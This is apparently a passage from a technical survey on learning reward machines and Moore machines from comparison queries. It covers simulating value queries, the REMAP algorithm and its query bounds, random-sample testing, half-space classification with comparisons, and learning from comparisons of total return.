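If the teacher compares final outputs and answers "equal" for ties, comparisons and value queries can each simulate the other, so we can say exactly how they relate.

A learner with value queries can simulate a comparison by querying the value of each sequence and comparing the two. Any learner that uses q comparisons can therefore be replaced by one that uses at most 2q value queries.

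In the other direction, the learner keeps a sorted list of representatives, one sequence for each output it has met so far. To place a new sequence, it compares the sequence with the middle representative. If the answer is "equal", the learner has found the output. Otherwise it continues in the upper or lower half of the list. With r representatives this takes at most ⌊log₂ r⌋ + 1 comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding down. If no representative matches, the sequence has a new output and becomes a representative itself. The list never has more than V entries, so N value queries turn into at most

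N × (⌊log₂ V⌋ + 1)

three-way comparisons. In the treasure hunt of the first section, suppose the learner has a representative for each of the rewards 10, 70, 80, 95 and 180. A new sequence that ends on 95 beats the representative for 80 and then ties with the representative for 95. This takes two comparisons, and no sequence takes more than three.

The learner never receives the outputs' numerical values, so it assigns its own labels. It can label the first output 0, a better one 1, and a later one that falls between them 0.5. These labels preserve the order of the outputs, which is enough for L* and L# because they only check whether two outputs are the same. The learner for weighted automata does arithmetic with the answers, so invented labels would give it wrong results.

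Suppose the best learner needs Q value queries for some class of machines. The best comparison learner then needs at least about Q/2 comparisons, and at most Q(⌊log₂ V⌋ + 1) to find the machine up to the names of its outputs. Any lower bound on value queries therefore gives a lower bound on comparisons that is about half as large. For example, a learner without equivalence queries needs at least (k − 1)r(r − 1)/2 comparisons for the machines built from a corridor and a ring in the previous section.

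A learner that knows there are only two outputs can replace all but one of its membership queries with comparisons without asking more queries in total. It asks a membership query about its first sequence and compares every other sequence with that one. If the first sequence is rejected, "equal" means rejected and "better" means accepted. The upper bound for L# therefore stays at 239 queries for six states, four letters and counterexamples of up to 16 letters.

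More outputs widen the gap. The previous section had a machine with four letters and six states with distinct outputs, for which 25 value queries suffice. The simulation turns these queries into at most 75 comparisons. Some machine of this kind needs at least 30, because the 18 unknown transitions of the circle family allow 6¹⁸ machines, and 29 three-way answers cannot distinguish that many.

Placing sequences among representatives is the same task as sorting a list with many repeated entries, which has precise known bounds. They use the entropy H, the average number of bits needed to record one output, which is log₂ V if all outputs are equally common and smaller if some are rarer than others. Gagie and Nekrich (2009) proved in *Tight Bounds for Online Stable Sorting* that a learner that places each sequence before looking at the next needs about (H + 1)N three-way comparisons in the worst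 case, and that this number is enough if there are few outputs compared with N. For equally common outputs, this matches the formula above. The extra 1 is the comparison that confirms a tie. A learner that knows it has already met every output can sometimes skip this comparison, because enough strict answers leave only one candidate.

Reward machines often output 0 after most sequences, which makes H small. Suppose 85% of sequences have output 0 and three other outputs have 5% each. Then H + 1 is 1.85, while the simulation's bound for four outputs is 3. A learner that compares each sequence first with the representative for 0, and then with the middle one of the other three, needs 1.25 comparisons per sequence on average. Gagie and Nekrich's learner doesn't have to know the frequencies in advance, because it arranges its comparisons by the frequencies it has seen so far.

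They also bounded the number of comparisons needed when the teacher answers only "at most as good" or "better", with no separate answer for ties. The number is about (H + 2)N, so the option to say "equal" saves about one comparison per sequence. Losing that option adds few comparisons because this teacher always answers a tie with "at most as good". The learner can show the pair in both orders, and if each sequence comes out "at most as good" as the other, they are equal. If the teacher instead breaks ties by a private preference, showing the pair in both orders reveals nothing new.

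These figures are for learners that must place each sequence as soon as it arrives. A learner that collects its sequences first can do better, as with the 667 comparisons for 1,000 sequences. *Quicksort Is Optimal For Many Equal Keys* (2016) reports that the best lower bound for this case, by Munro and Raman, is roughly (H − 1.44)N comparisons. With only two outputs, H is at most 1, so the bound is negative and useless.

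### One tie rules out two words

The combination lock of the previous section shows that the factor of 2 in the first direction is not an artefact of the proof. With membership queries alone, the learner may have to try 65,535 of the 65,536 codes.

Comparing two codes at a time takes fewer queries. If the teacher says "equal", both codes are wrong, because only one code is right. If the teacher names a winner, that is the right code. The learner can therefore split the codes into pairs and find the right one in at most 32,768 comparisons. No learner can always succeed with fewer, because if every answer is "equal", 32,767 comparisons rule out at most 65,534 codes, and at least two remaining codes fit all the answers. The ratio of 65,535 to 32,768 is just under 2.

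If all codes are equally likely, the first membership query gives about 0.00027 bits and the first comparison about 0.00053. Both are tiny because the learner can predict the answer almost with certainty. The 1.5 bits in the table depend on the outputs being evenly mixed, and they will not be if the sequences are chosen at random for a task with a rare reward.

A teacher with a membership-respecting order gives less help with the lock. If the teacher's preferences between wrong codes are unrelated to the correct code, the learner can conclude from a comparison only that the loser is wrong. Finding the best of 65,536 codes then takes 65,535 comparisons, the same number as with membership queries.

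### What order alone leaves open

Two machines can order all sequences identically and still have different outputs. Hsiung and colleagues call a hypothesis order-respecting equivalent to the target if, for every pair of sequences, the two agree on which has the higher output or whether the outputs are equal. Exact equivalence implies this, but not the reverse. Such a hypothesis groups sequences in the same way as the target and ranks the groups in the same order. In its smallest form, it has the same states and transitions as the target. Only the output values can differ, in any way that preserves their order.

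Comparing final outputs cannot determine those numbers, and they matter to an agent that adds up rewards. In the treasure hunt, the guide route (10, 70, 95, 180) totals 355 and the equipment route (10, 80, 80, 180) totals 350. Suppose a learner has the order right and assigns the five rewards the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both routes then total 12. If it assigns 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 instead, the guide route totals 16 and the equipment route 18, and an agent trained on this machine will choose the wrong route.

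The learner can find the rewards by making one value query for each of the V representatives. If any number could be a reward, all V queries are necessary, because an output the learner hasn't asked about could be slightly larger or smaller without changing the order. If the learner has a list of the possible outputs and knows that all of them occur, it needs no value queries, since the order already matches outputs to numbers. If some listed outputs don't occur, it needs at least one value query and at most V.

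When the only possible outputs are 0 and 1, one strict comparison shows that the higher sequence has value 1 and the other has value 0. If every comparison ties, the machine may accept every sequence or none, and comparisons cannot tell these cases apart. This happens with the coffee machine at the start of the run, when the learner has compared only the empty sequence, c and o. All three tie, so the learner has no reason to propose "always 0" over "always 1" until it makes one membership query.

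Hsiung and colleagues' learner, REMAP, instead gets the numbers from equivalence queries, where the teacher returns the correct output along with each counterexample. They prove that each counterexample reveals the number for at most one further output. Getting a number this way can take more work than a value query about one sequence, which would also provide it. They also consider weaker feedback, such as the teacher saying only that the hypothesis's output for the counterexample is wrong. If the learner has a list of ten possible outputs, this eliminates one of them.

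A teacher who can only compare cannot give a correct output. Such a teacher could still check for order-respecting equivalence, but a counterexample would have to be a pair of sequences that the hypothesis and the target rank differently. If the learner proposes a machine that accepts nothing for the combination lock, the counterexample is the right code paired with any other sequence, which gives the learner as much information as the code alone would. But if the target accepts everything and the learner proposes a machine that accepts nothing, no such pair exists, and the teacher has to confirm the hypothesis.

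### Why comparisons help far more with half-spaces

Two value queries can replace each comparison of final outputs, so these comparisons can at best halve the number of questions. In another well-known problem, comparisons reduce that number from about n to about log n. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, studied a learner that must find which side of an unknown boundary each of n points is on. The boundary is a line in the plane and a flat surface in higher dimensions.

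The teacher has a function f(x) = a·x − b, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and whose absolute value grows with x's distance from the boundary. A label query returns the sign of f(x). A comparison query returns which of f(x) and f(y) is larger, so for two points on the positive side it shows which one is closer to the boundary.

If the points lie on a line and the boundary is a single threshold, the learner needs no comparisons, because binary search finds the threshold with about log₂ n labels. In the plane, labels alone can require a query for every point. If the n points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. When the teacher keeps answering "positive", each label rules out only one possible position for the lone negative point, just as each "no" rules out one code of the lock.

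Kane and colleagues' method for the plane works in rounds. In each round the learner does the following:

- It draws 30 of the points that still have no label, and asks for their labels.
- It uses at most 30 comparisons to find the positive point closest to the boundary, q, and the negative point closest to it.
- It draws the convex hull of the positive points, which is the smallest polygon that contains them all, and finds the two corners p and r next to q.
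- It marks as positive every point inside the angle at q between the directions of p and r, and does the same on the negative side.

The marking is safe because the learner knows from the comparisons that f(p) and f(r) are at least f(q), so f does not fall when one moves from q towards p or r. Any point inside the angle can be reached from q by moving some distance in each of these two directions. Since f changes at a constant rate along any straight line, f at that point is at least f(q), which is positive. On the circle, if all 30 labels are positive, the only points left unmarked are those on the two arcs next to q, about one fifteenth of the total.

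In general, each round labels at least half of the remaining points with probability at least 1/2. A million points therefore take about 40 rounds on average, or about 2,400 queries instead of a million.

Kane and colleagues trace the saving in queries to a quantity they call the inference dimension. It is the smallest number k such that, for any k points and any possible boundary, the label of at least one point follows from the answers to all queries about the others. It is 3 for thresholds on a line and 5 for half-planes. If it is k, a learner can label n points using a number of queries that grows as k log k × log n. If it is larger than k, some set of k points requires at least k/2 queries, because each comparison involves only two points and the label of any point left out of every query stays undetermined. The same argument applies to the combination lock. If the lock may have no code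 at all, ruling out 65,535 codes doesn't determine whether the last one works, so the inference dimension exceeds 65,536.

Half-spaces in three or more dimensions have the same problem as the lock. Kane and colleagues construct n points in three-dimensional space and n + 1 boundaries. One boundary puts all the points on the same side, and each of the others puts a different single point on the opposite side. The distances from the boundary grow so quickly from one point to the next that every boundary ranks the points by distance in the same order. Comparisons among the points the learner has already examined therefore give no information about the one it hasn't, and it needs a number of queries proportional to n. Comparisons reduce the number of queries again if the points' coordinates have limited precision, or if no point is too close to the boundary and the number of dimensions is moderate.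 If each point takes B bits to write down, the learner needs roughly B log n queries.

It also comes back for typical points instead of the worst arrangement. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, let the learner get a small fraction ε of the points wrong. They found that in high dimensions, a learner that chooses its points but gets only labels may need almost 1/ε queries, and one that can compare points but must take them at random needs a number proportional to 1/ε. A learner that can both choose and compare needs about d log(1/ε) queries in d dimensions if the points come from a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, extended such results to teachers who sometimes answer wrongly and repeat the same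 wrong answer when asked again.

A comparison has this power over half-spaces because its answer depends on the value of f, while a label gives only the sign of f. Two positive points almost always have different values of f, and no number of labels would show which is larger. Two simpler queries therefore can't replace one comparison for half-spaces. When the teacher of a Moore machine compares final outputs, the two outputs determine the answer. For two accepted sequences the answer is always "equal", so the learner doesn't find out which came closer to being rejected.

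A membership-respecting order lies between these cases. It may contain a great deal of information about how close a sequence comes to succeeding, but knowing only that the order respects membership isn't enough for the learner to interpret that information. Every inference made by Kane and colleagues' learner uses the assumption that the teacher's order comes from a function that changes at a constant rate along straight lines.

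The lock shows how much such knowledge can help. Suppose the teacher prefers whichever code has more correct events before its first mistake, and calls two codes equal if they have the same number. This order is membership-respecting, because the right code is better than all the others. To find the first event, the learner compares two codes that differ only there. If one wins, its first event is correct. If they tie, the learner compares two codes with the other two events in first place, and one of them wins. The learner then does the same for the next position. Eight positions take at most 16 comparisons, against 32,768 when the teacher compares final outputs.

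A person who watches two failed attempts may well judge them in this way, but the learner has to know that. If the teacher prefers codes for some other reason, such as how few different events they use, the same 16 comparisons can produce a wrong code. One membership query will reveal the error, but it won't show which of the 16 answers the learner misread.

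## Learning from comparisons of final outputs

The simulation in the previous section turns any learner that uses value queries into one that uses comparisons. REMAP, by Hsiung and colleagues, uses comparisons more directly. It keeps the table of L* but fills it with variables instead of outputs. Their proofs show which parts of the learning need only the answers "equal" and "better", and where the learner still depends on numbers from the teacher.

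Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) presented the first version of the method in *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences*. Later versions cover Moore machines in general and need far fewer comparisons. In every version, the learner and the teacher share the input alphabet and a finite list of possible outputs, and the proofs assume that the teacher never makes a mistake.

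### How REMAP works

The REMAP learner cannot query the outputs that belong in the L* table, so it fills each cell with a variable for that cell's sequence, such as x₁ or x₂. Cells with the same sequence share a variable. Each comparison then becomes a condition on two variables, such as x₁ = x₂ if the sequences are equally good or x₁ > x₂ if the first is better.

Whenever the table gains cells, the learner does the following:

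- It sorts the new sequences with quicksort. It picks one of them at random, compares the others with it, and repeats this within the better group and the worse group. Then it merges the result into the sorted list of older sequences.
- It collects variables that are equal into classes, picks one representative for each class, and writes the representative in place of the other members throughout the table. Hsiung and colleagues call this step unification. Afterwards the table contains at most V different variables, however many cells it has.
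- It checks whether the table is closed and consistent, as in L*, by comparing variables where L* compares outputs. If a check fails, it adds a row or a column and starts again with the new cells.

Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024) point out in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* that if the teacher compares final outputs, the answers always determine whether two variables are equal. The learner can therefore unify variables without ever having to undo a merger. This is no longer true when the teacher compares total returns.

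Once the table passes both checks, the learner builds a machine from it. The distinct rows are the states, the lower rows give the transitions, and the output of each state is a variable. This symbolic hypothesis represents many ordinary machines, one for each way of assigning the variables numbers from the list without violating an inequality. If the list has V outputs and the table has r representatives in a known order, there are as many assignments as ways to choose r of the V outputs. With three representatives and the five rewards of the treasure hunt, there are ten. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, chooses one of these assignments, and the learner submits the resulting machine in an equivalence query.

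If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample and its correct output. The learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table, places the new sequences by comparison, and records the output as one more condition.

### The coffee machine by comparison

The coffee machine shows how this differs from L*. To keep the count simple, suppose the learner compares each new sequence with the empty sequence ε instead of sorting. The possible outputs are 0 and 1, so a sequence that ties with ε has the same output, and a sequence that beats ε has the other output.

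| Event | New sequences | Tie with ε | Better than ε | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | c, o | c, o | none | 2 |
| counterexample co | co, cc, coc, coo | cc | co, coc, coo | 4 |
| new column for the suffix o | oo, cco, coco, cooo | oo | cco, coco, cooo | 4 |

The table contains the same 11 sequences as the L* run, and the learner places ten of them with one comparison each. At the start, all three variables merge into one, x, and the symbolic hypothesis has a single state with output x. The solver may set x to 0 or 1.

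Suppose the learner guesses that ε has output 0, and the teacher returns co with output 1. In the L* run, this answer showed that co and ε lead to different states, because the learner had already asked about ε. Here the guess might be wrong. Every sequence might have output 1, in which case the single state was right. The learner therefore compares co with ε. Since co is better, ε has output 0 and co has output 1, and no later hypothesis can have wrong numbers. The learner adds the column for o, finds three states and submits the correct machine. The run takes 10 comparisons and two equivalence queries, against 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries for L*.

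If the solver chooses 1, the hypothesis outputs 1 on every sequence, and the shortest counterexample is ε, with output 0. This gives x = 0 and adds nothing to the table, because ε is already there. The learner submits the single-state hypothesis again, now with output 0, and then receives co. The wrong guess requires one extra equivalence query but no extra comparisons.

The number of equivalence queries depends on which counterexample the teacher returns. If the teacher answers the wrong guess with c instead of ε, c moves to the upper part of the table and the learner compares co while filling the new row. It then finds all three states before submitting another guess, so the run again takes two equivalence queries.

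The solver cannot guess the output values wrongly if the first comparisons separate them. Hsiung and colleagues use an example with two letters, a and b, where the output is 1 after any number of a's followed by a single b, and 0 otherwise. The learner's first table contains ε, a and b, and b is better than the other two. Only two outputs are possible, so this ranking fixes both values. The first hypothesis has two states, and the teacher rejects it with the sequence bab, whose output is 0. The second hypothesis has three states and is correct. The final table contains 14 sequences, so 13 comparisons are enough.

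### Why at most n + V − 1 equivalence queries are enough

REMAP stops only when the teacher confirms its hypothesis, so any machine it returns is correct. Hsiung and colleagues prove that it does stop, because each counterexample brings it closer to a fixed limit.

Their first theorem is that the machines a finished table allows all have the same states and transitions and differ only in their reward values, and that any other machine that fits the teacher's answers has more states. Angluin proved the same for the L* table, and her argument carries over because it uses only which rows differ.

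A counterexample c can then show four kinds of error:

- c was already in the table, and the solver had given its class the wrong number.
- c is new to the table and ties with a class that had the wrong number.
- c is new and has an output that no sequence in the table had. Its row differs from all the others, so the next hypothesis has an additional state.
- c is new and ties with a class whose number the learner already knew. The numbers are not to blame, so the transitions must be wrong, and by the first theorem every machine that fits the new answer has more states.

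In every case, the learner learns another number, gains a state, or both. It starts with one state and no known numbers, and can reach at most n states and V known numbers. Hsiung and colleagues therefore use (n − 1) + V as their bound on the number of equivalence queries.

Strictly, this distance counts only the failed queries, so adding the successful final query would give n + V. The bound still holds, because the learner never needs a separate query for the last number. A failure that adds no state always corrects the number of a class already in the table. If the table already contains all V outputs in order, the order determines their numbers, so there is nothing to correct. So at most V − 1 failures can correct a number without adding a state, and at most n − 1 can add a state. With the final query, the total is at most n + V − 1. If some outputs on the list never occur, at most V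 − 1 do occur, and the same bound follows.

For the coffee machine, the bound on equivalence queries is 4, but the learner never needs more than three. After at most one correction of the number, any counterexample must be a sequence with output 1. Such a sequence passes through all three states, so the learner discovers them all when it adds the sequence's prefixes.

### How many comparisons the table needs

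The second half of the theorem, Theorem 3 in the paper, bounds the comparisons. The count is the same as for the L* table, except that there may be n + V − 1 counterexamples instead of n − 1. The number of distinct sequences, N, is therefore at most

(n + m(n + V − 1)) × (1 + k) × n.

For a machine with six states, four letters and three outputs, and counterexamples of up to six letters, this is 54 × 5 × 6 = 1,620 sequences. With the 32 letters that five propositions produce, it is 10,692. If k is constant, N grows as mn², because n states can have at most n outputs. Sorting N sequences takes a number of comparisons proportional to N ln N, which gives Hsiung and colleagues' bound of O(mn² ln(mn²)).

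The L* formula gives 1,080 sequences for the same machine. The other 540 come from allowing V more counterexamples, whose prefixes REMAP adds to the table even when only a number was wrong. The learner could avoid this by first comparing the counterexample with the prefix of the state the hypothesis assigns it to. If the two tie, the hypothesis has put the sequence in the right class, so the learner can correct the number without changing the table.

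The argument for N ln N also needs a small repair. The bound is derived for a single sort of the whole table, but the learner sorts new sequences in batches and merges each batch into the old list. Merging even a small batch one step at a time may require going through most of the list. The number of batches can grow with n, so in the worst case the merging alone could take about nN comparisons, which is more than N ln N for large machines. If the learner instead inserts each new sequence by binary search, each insertion takes at most about log₂ N comparisons, and the bound holds.

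### Replacing log N with log V

The N sequences have at most V different outputs, so they don't need a full sort. The learner described in the previous section keeps one representative for each output and places a new sequence among them with at most ⌊log₂ V⌋ + 1 comparisons. Using this method on REMAP's table takes O(N log V) comparisons instead of O(N log N).

The proofs remain valid without the comparisons that the learner skips. A sequence that ties with a representative ties with every member of the representative's class, and it ranks above or below every other class just as the representative does. The learner can therefore derive every condition that a full sort would have given it. The table goes through the same stages, the solver has the same choices, and the bound of n + V − 1 equivalence queries still holds.

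A learner that knows it has seen every output can skip the comparison that confirms a tie, so it needs at most ⌊log₂ V⌋ comparisons for each new sequence. With two or three outputs, that is one comparison. If the coffee learner didn't know that there are only two outputs, it would have to check whether each sequence that beats ε also ties with co, and the run would take 15 comparisons instead of 10.

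L# asks about fewer sequences than any version of the table, so we can apply the same method to it. Vaandrager and colleagues bound its queries by O(kn² + n log m). Multiplying this by log V is valid for these reasons:

- L# only checks whether two outputs are the same, and the representatives tell it that.
- A comparison concerns only the final outputs, but Wissmann's version of the bound also holds for a teacher who returns only the last output.
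- A hypothesis now also needs numbers, and these may be wrong. When a counterexample arrives, the learner compares it with the prefix of the state where the hypothesis puts it. If they tie, the learner corrects the number. Otherwise it runs the usual binary search on the counterexample. The first kind of counterexample occurs at most V − 1 times without adding a state, and the second at most n − 1 times.

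The theorems above give a learner that uses O((kn² + n log m) log V) comparisons and at most n + V − 1 equivalence queries. This derivation appears to be unpublished, although each step is standard.

The table shows the bounds for six states, four letters, three outputs and counterexamples of up to six letters. For L#, Wissmann's formula gives 232 queries, and we add the seven possible counterexamples.

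| Method | Sequences at most | Comparisons at most |
|---|---|---|
| REMAP, first version (every pair) | 1,620 | 1,311,390 |
| REMAP, binary search in the full sorted list | 1,620 | 15,773 |
| REMAP, binary search among representatives | 1,620 | 3,240 |
| L# with representatives | 239 | 478 |

In some cases no learner can avoid the factor log V. If every state has a different output, then V = n, and the learner can find every transition by placing only kn + 1 sequences, which takes about kn log₂ n comparisons. By the counting argument of the previous section, some machines of this kind need at least (k − 1)n log₃ n comparisons without equivalence queries, so the two figures differ only by a constant factor.

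Methods that make fewer comparisons are also less able to detect a teacher's mistakes. When the learner compares every pair, a wrong answer will often contradict others. In the coffee machine, the first version of REMAP would make 55 comparisons among the 11 sequences, and a single wrong answer about cc and ε would conflict with many of the rest. When the learner makes only 10 comparisons, no answer can contradict another. If the teacher wrongly says that cc is better than ε, the learner concludes that a second c completes the delivery, and it detects the mistake only when the teacher returns cc as a counterexample with output 0. The conditions then have no solution, because ε would need an output below 0. In Hsiung and colleagues' implementation, the teacher is a program that runs both sequences through the true machine, so it never gives a wrong answer. They leave inconsistent teachers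 to future work.

### The numbers that come with the counterexamples

Hsiung and colleagues use comparisons because, they argue, no realistic teacher could know the exact reward for every sequence, and people are better at comparing. Their equivalence query still requires an exact reward whenever a hypothesis fails, since the teacher must find a sequence on which it is wrong and state the correct output. In the example with six states and three outputs, this can happen seven times.

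Giving the learner a counterexample's correct output is more informative than saying only that its prediction is wrong when there are three or more possible outputs. With two, the learner can already infer the correct output, because if 0 is wrong the answer must be 1. With three or more, knowing the output can also reduce the number of comparisons, since a counterexample whose output already belongs to a known class can be added to that class without any.

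The bound of n + V − 1 assumes that the teacher states the correct value, which Hsiung and colleagues call strong feedback. Weak feedback, mentioned in the previous section, can take many more rounds. Suppose the list contains ten possible rewards, the machine uses five of them, and the learner has found all five classes and their order. The lowest class could have any of the six lowest rewards, the next class any reward from the second to the seventh, and so on, so each class has six candidates. With strong feedback, the learner needs at most five corrections to determine all five rewards. With weak feedback, it can need 25 if it starts with the five highest rewards and the true ones are the five lowest.

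The finite list of outputs also matters. If a reward could be any real number, the order would never determine the last value, and the bound under strong feedback would rise by one, to n + V. Under weak feedback, learning could go on forever, since ruling out one real number at a time never leaves just one.

REMAP needs these numbers only to label the states, so the teacher could instead give one number for each class at the end, as the previous section described. The equivalence queries would then have to find errors in the classes without using numbers, which is possible if the learner tests its hypothesis on samples.

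### Testing on random sequences

Hsiung and colleagues also analyse REMAP with Angluin's substitute for equivalence queries, which tests the hypothesis on random sequences and uses the first mismatch as the counterexample. They want the accepted machine, with probability at least 1 − d, to be wrong on at most a fraction t of sequences drawn from the same distribution.

To achieve this, the teacher has to draw at least

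(1/t) × (ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

sequences for the i-th equivalence query, rounded up. This is Theorem 4 in the paper. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction t of sequences passes r independent tests with probability at most (1 − t)^r, which is at most e^(−tr). With the number of tests above, this probability is at most d/2^i. The probabilities for all rounds together, d/2 + d/4 + d/8 and so on, cannot exceed d, however many rounds the learner needs.

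Take the machine with six states and three outputs, and set both t and d to 0.05. There can be up to eight rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sequences | 74 | 88 | 102 | 116 | 130 | 144 | 157 | 171 |

The teacher tests at most 982 sequences in total and needs the correct output for each one it tests. The number may be lower because the teacher stops at the first mismatch and the learner may finish early. Each round has more tests than the last because the number of rounds is not known beforehand. With a known limit of eight rounds, each round could have a failure probability of d/8, and 102 tests per round, or 816 in total, would be enough.

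The total over all rounds grows with the square of n + V (Theorem 5). For 20 states and three outputs, with the same tolerances, it is already more than 4,800.

The proof of Theorem 4 contains a false claim that it does not need. Hsiung and colleagues argue that the error falls from each hypothesis to the next, because a sequence that the learner has classified correctly never becomes misclassified. This fails for a small combination lock with letters a and b, where only the sequence aa has output 1. If the solver guesses 0, the first hypothesis outputs 0 everywhere and is wrong only on aa. After the counterexample aa, the table has three distinct rows, and the learner submits a machine that returns to its start state after any mistake, so it wrongly accepts baa, abaa and many other sequences.

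The sampling teacher in the experiments draws the length of a sequence from a geometric distribution with mean 5 and chooses the letters uniformly. Under this distribution the error rises from 4% for the first hypothesis to about 9% for the second, so with t = 0.05 only the first is good enough. The theorem still holds because the sum over rounds bounds the probability that any bad hypothesis passes its tests, and this bound doesn't depend on the order in which good and bad hypotheses appear.

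### Sampling with comparisons only

Comparisons can replace the labels in these tests. The hypothesis sends each sampled sequence to some state, and the learner has a prefix in its table that leads to that state. The learner asks the teacher to compare the sequence with this prefix. If they tie, the hypothesis has put the sequence in the right class. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample. Each test takes one comparison, regardless of the number of outputs.

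A wrong number can no longer cause a failure, because the tests don't use the numbers. Only the n − 1 failures that add a state remain, so there are at most n rounds. For six states, the rounds take at most 74 + 88 + 102 + 116 + 130 + 144 = 654 comparisons. At the end, the learner makes one value query for a sequence in each class, so the teacher states at most three numbers instead of 982. The accepted machine has the same guarantee.

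Even so, for small machines and these tolerances, checking the answer can take more comparisons than finding it. The check takes 654, while L# with representatives needs 478 to build its hypotheses in the example above. The 478 assumes counterexamples of at most six letters. A random sequence can be longer, but its length affects the bound only through its logarithm.

The usefulness of the guarantee also depends on the distribution. The distribution from Hsiung and colleagues' experiments works well for the coffee machine. Five ninths of the sequences have output 1, so a teacher who tests the hypothesis "always 0" finds a counterexample after fewer than two samples on average. For the lock with eight events and four letters, a random sequence has the right length with probability 0.042, and a sequence of that length is the right code with probability 1 in 65,536. The hypothesis "always 0"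 is therefore wrong on about one sequence in 1.6 million, and it passes the first round of 74 tests almost every time. This is consistent with the theorem, since the error is far below 5%, but an agent trained on the accepted machine would never receive a reward. To rule out "always 0" with the same confidence, the teacher would have to set t below that error and draw about 5.8 million sequences in the first round alone.

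## Learning from comparisons of total return

REMAP's teacher compares the outputs of the states in which two sequences end. Most work on learning rewards from people instead assumes that a person prefers the trajectory (a record of the states an agent visited and the actions it took) with the higher return, a model described in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026). The two assumptions lead to the same answers for some tasks, but for others a teacher who compares returns can leave the learner unable to tell whether two histories lead to the same state.

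### When the two readings agree

If the coffee errand gives a reward of 1 only once, at delivery, the return of each sequence equals the final output of the three-state coffee machine. A teacher who compares returns therefore gives the same answers as one who compares final outputs, and REMAP can learn from either. The learner then gets the reward machine by placing a reward of 1 on the transition where the output rises from 0 to 1.

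This works whenever the return can take only finitely many values, but the Moore machine that outputs the running total may need more states than the reward machine. Suppose the treasure hunt ends with the sale and its reward machine has six states (start, map, guide, equipment, treasure and end). The running totals are 0, 10, 80, 175 and 355 with the guide, and 0, 10, 90, 170 and 350 with the equipment. The Moore machine needs eight states because there are eight different totals. The two routes need separate states even after the treasure, because their totals stay 5 apart.

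A task with unbounded total return has no such Moore machine. One of the gridworld tasks that Hsiung and colleagues use for REMAP is a continuous patrol between rooms. A minimal version has two rooms, a and b, and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches b after visiting a. The reward machine has two states, "go to a" and "go to b". A teacher who compares final rewards only distinguishes 0 from 1, but the total return can be any non-negative integer. A sequence of 20 letters can contain 0 to 10 laps, so it has 11 possible returns, and longer sequences have more.

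### Why the table never closes

Let G(p) be the total reward after a prefix p, and let g(u, e) be the reward that a continuation e earns from state u. If p leads to u, the total after both is

G(pe) = G(p) + g(u, e).

Two prefixes p and q that lead to the same state u have the same g(u, e) for every e, but their rows in the table differ by the constant G(p) − G(q). Here are four rows for the patrol.

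| Prefix | Total after suffix ε | after b | after ab | Row minus its first entry | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | go to a |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | go to b |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | go to a |
| abab | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0, 0, 1 | go to a |

If REMAP receives comparisons of total return, it treats the rows for ε, ab and abab as three different states. After the counterexample ab, it adds the column b, and the row for aba then matches no upper row. The learner moves aba to the upper part of the table, but the row for abab matches no upper row either. The same thing happens with every further lap, so the learner never submits a second hypothesis.

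With value queries, the learner can subtract the first entry from each row, which removes the constant. The table then has two distinct rows, one for each state. (The weighted automata described earlier handle the constant differently, by giving the running total an entry of its own.)

A teacher who compares pe with qe gives the learner only the sign of

[G(p) − G(q)] + [g(u, e) − g(v, e)],

where q leads to state v. If the first bracket is larger than the second can ever be, the sign is the same for every e. In the patrol, abab is two laps ahead of both ε and a, and no state is ever worth more than one extra lap. So abab wins against both on every continuation, and these comparisons never show which of the two states it leads to.

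### When the sign is enough, and when it isn't

The learner can find out more about the patrol by comparing a sequence with the same sequence minus its last step. One such comparison gives the reward of that step. If ababb ties with abab, the last b earned 0. If ab beats a, the b earned 1, since the only possible rewards are 0 and 1.

This trick works whenever at most one possible reward is positive and at most one is negative. L# needs only the last reward of each sequence, so its bound carries over unchanged. For six states, four letters and counterexamples of up to 16 letters, 239 comparisons and equivalence queries are enough, however many laps the sequences contain. A discount factor doesn't matter either, because it never changes the sign of a reward. But the teacher must be able to compare sequences of different lengths.

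Comparisons of total return can fail to identify a reward machine when two different positive rewards are possible. Suppose a courier's only event is x, the delivery of a parcel. One employer pays 1 for every parcel, and another alternates between 1 and 2. After one, two, three and four parcels, the totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 with the first employer and 1, 3, 4, 6 with the second. Delivering more parcels always earns more with either employer, so every comparison has the same answer. The first reward machine has one state and the second has two, but no number of comparisons can show which one the teacher has in mind. A single value query about xx would distinguish them.

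### Measuring a return against reference trajectories

Suppose the courier can also do a second job, y, which always pays 1. If the second employer's teacher says that xx ties with yyy, the learner knows that two parcels pay 3 in total. The sequences y, yy, yyy and so on are reference trajectories with known returns.

If every reward is a whole number between −10 and 10, the return of a 20-step trajectory is between −200 and 200, so it can take 401 values. With a reference for each value, the learner finds the return by binary search in at most ⌊log₂ 401⌋ + 1 = 9 three-way comparisons. Doubling the length to 40 steps allows 801 values and raises the maximum to 10 comparisons.

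To find the last reward of a sequence of up to 40 letters, the learner first measures the total reward before the last letter, which takes up to 10 comparisons. Finding the last reward then takes at most five more, because it has only 21 possible values. L# on six states and four letters therefore needs at most 239 × 15 = 3,585 comparisons. In general, this method multiplies the bound for L# by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible returns. So the number of comparisons is polynomial for whole-number rewards and a complete set of references.

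References are hard to find because, although some sequence yields each return the machine can produce, the learner doesn't know which one until it knows the machine. If the teacher first has to state the values of 801 references, that is more than the 478 value queries (two for each of the 239) the learner would need without comparisons. An agent may also be unable to produce a given reference in its environment. If rewards can be any real number, comparisons place the return between two references but don't determine it unless there is a tie.

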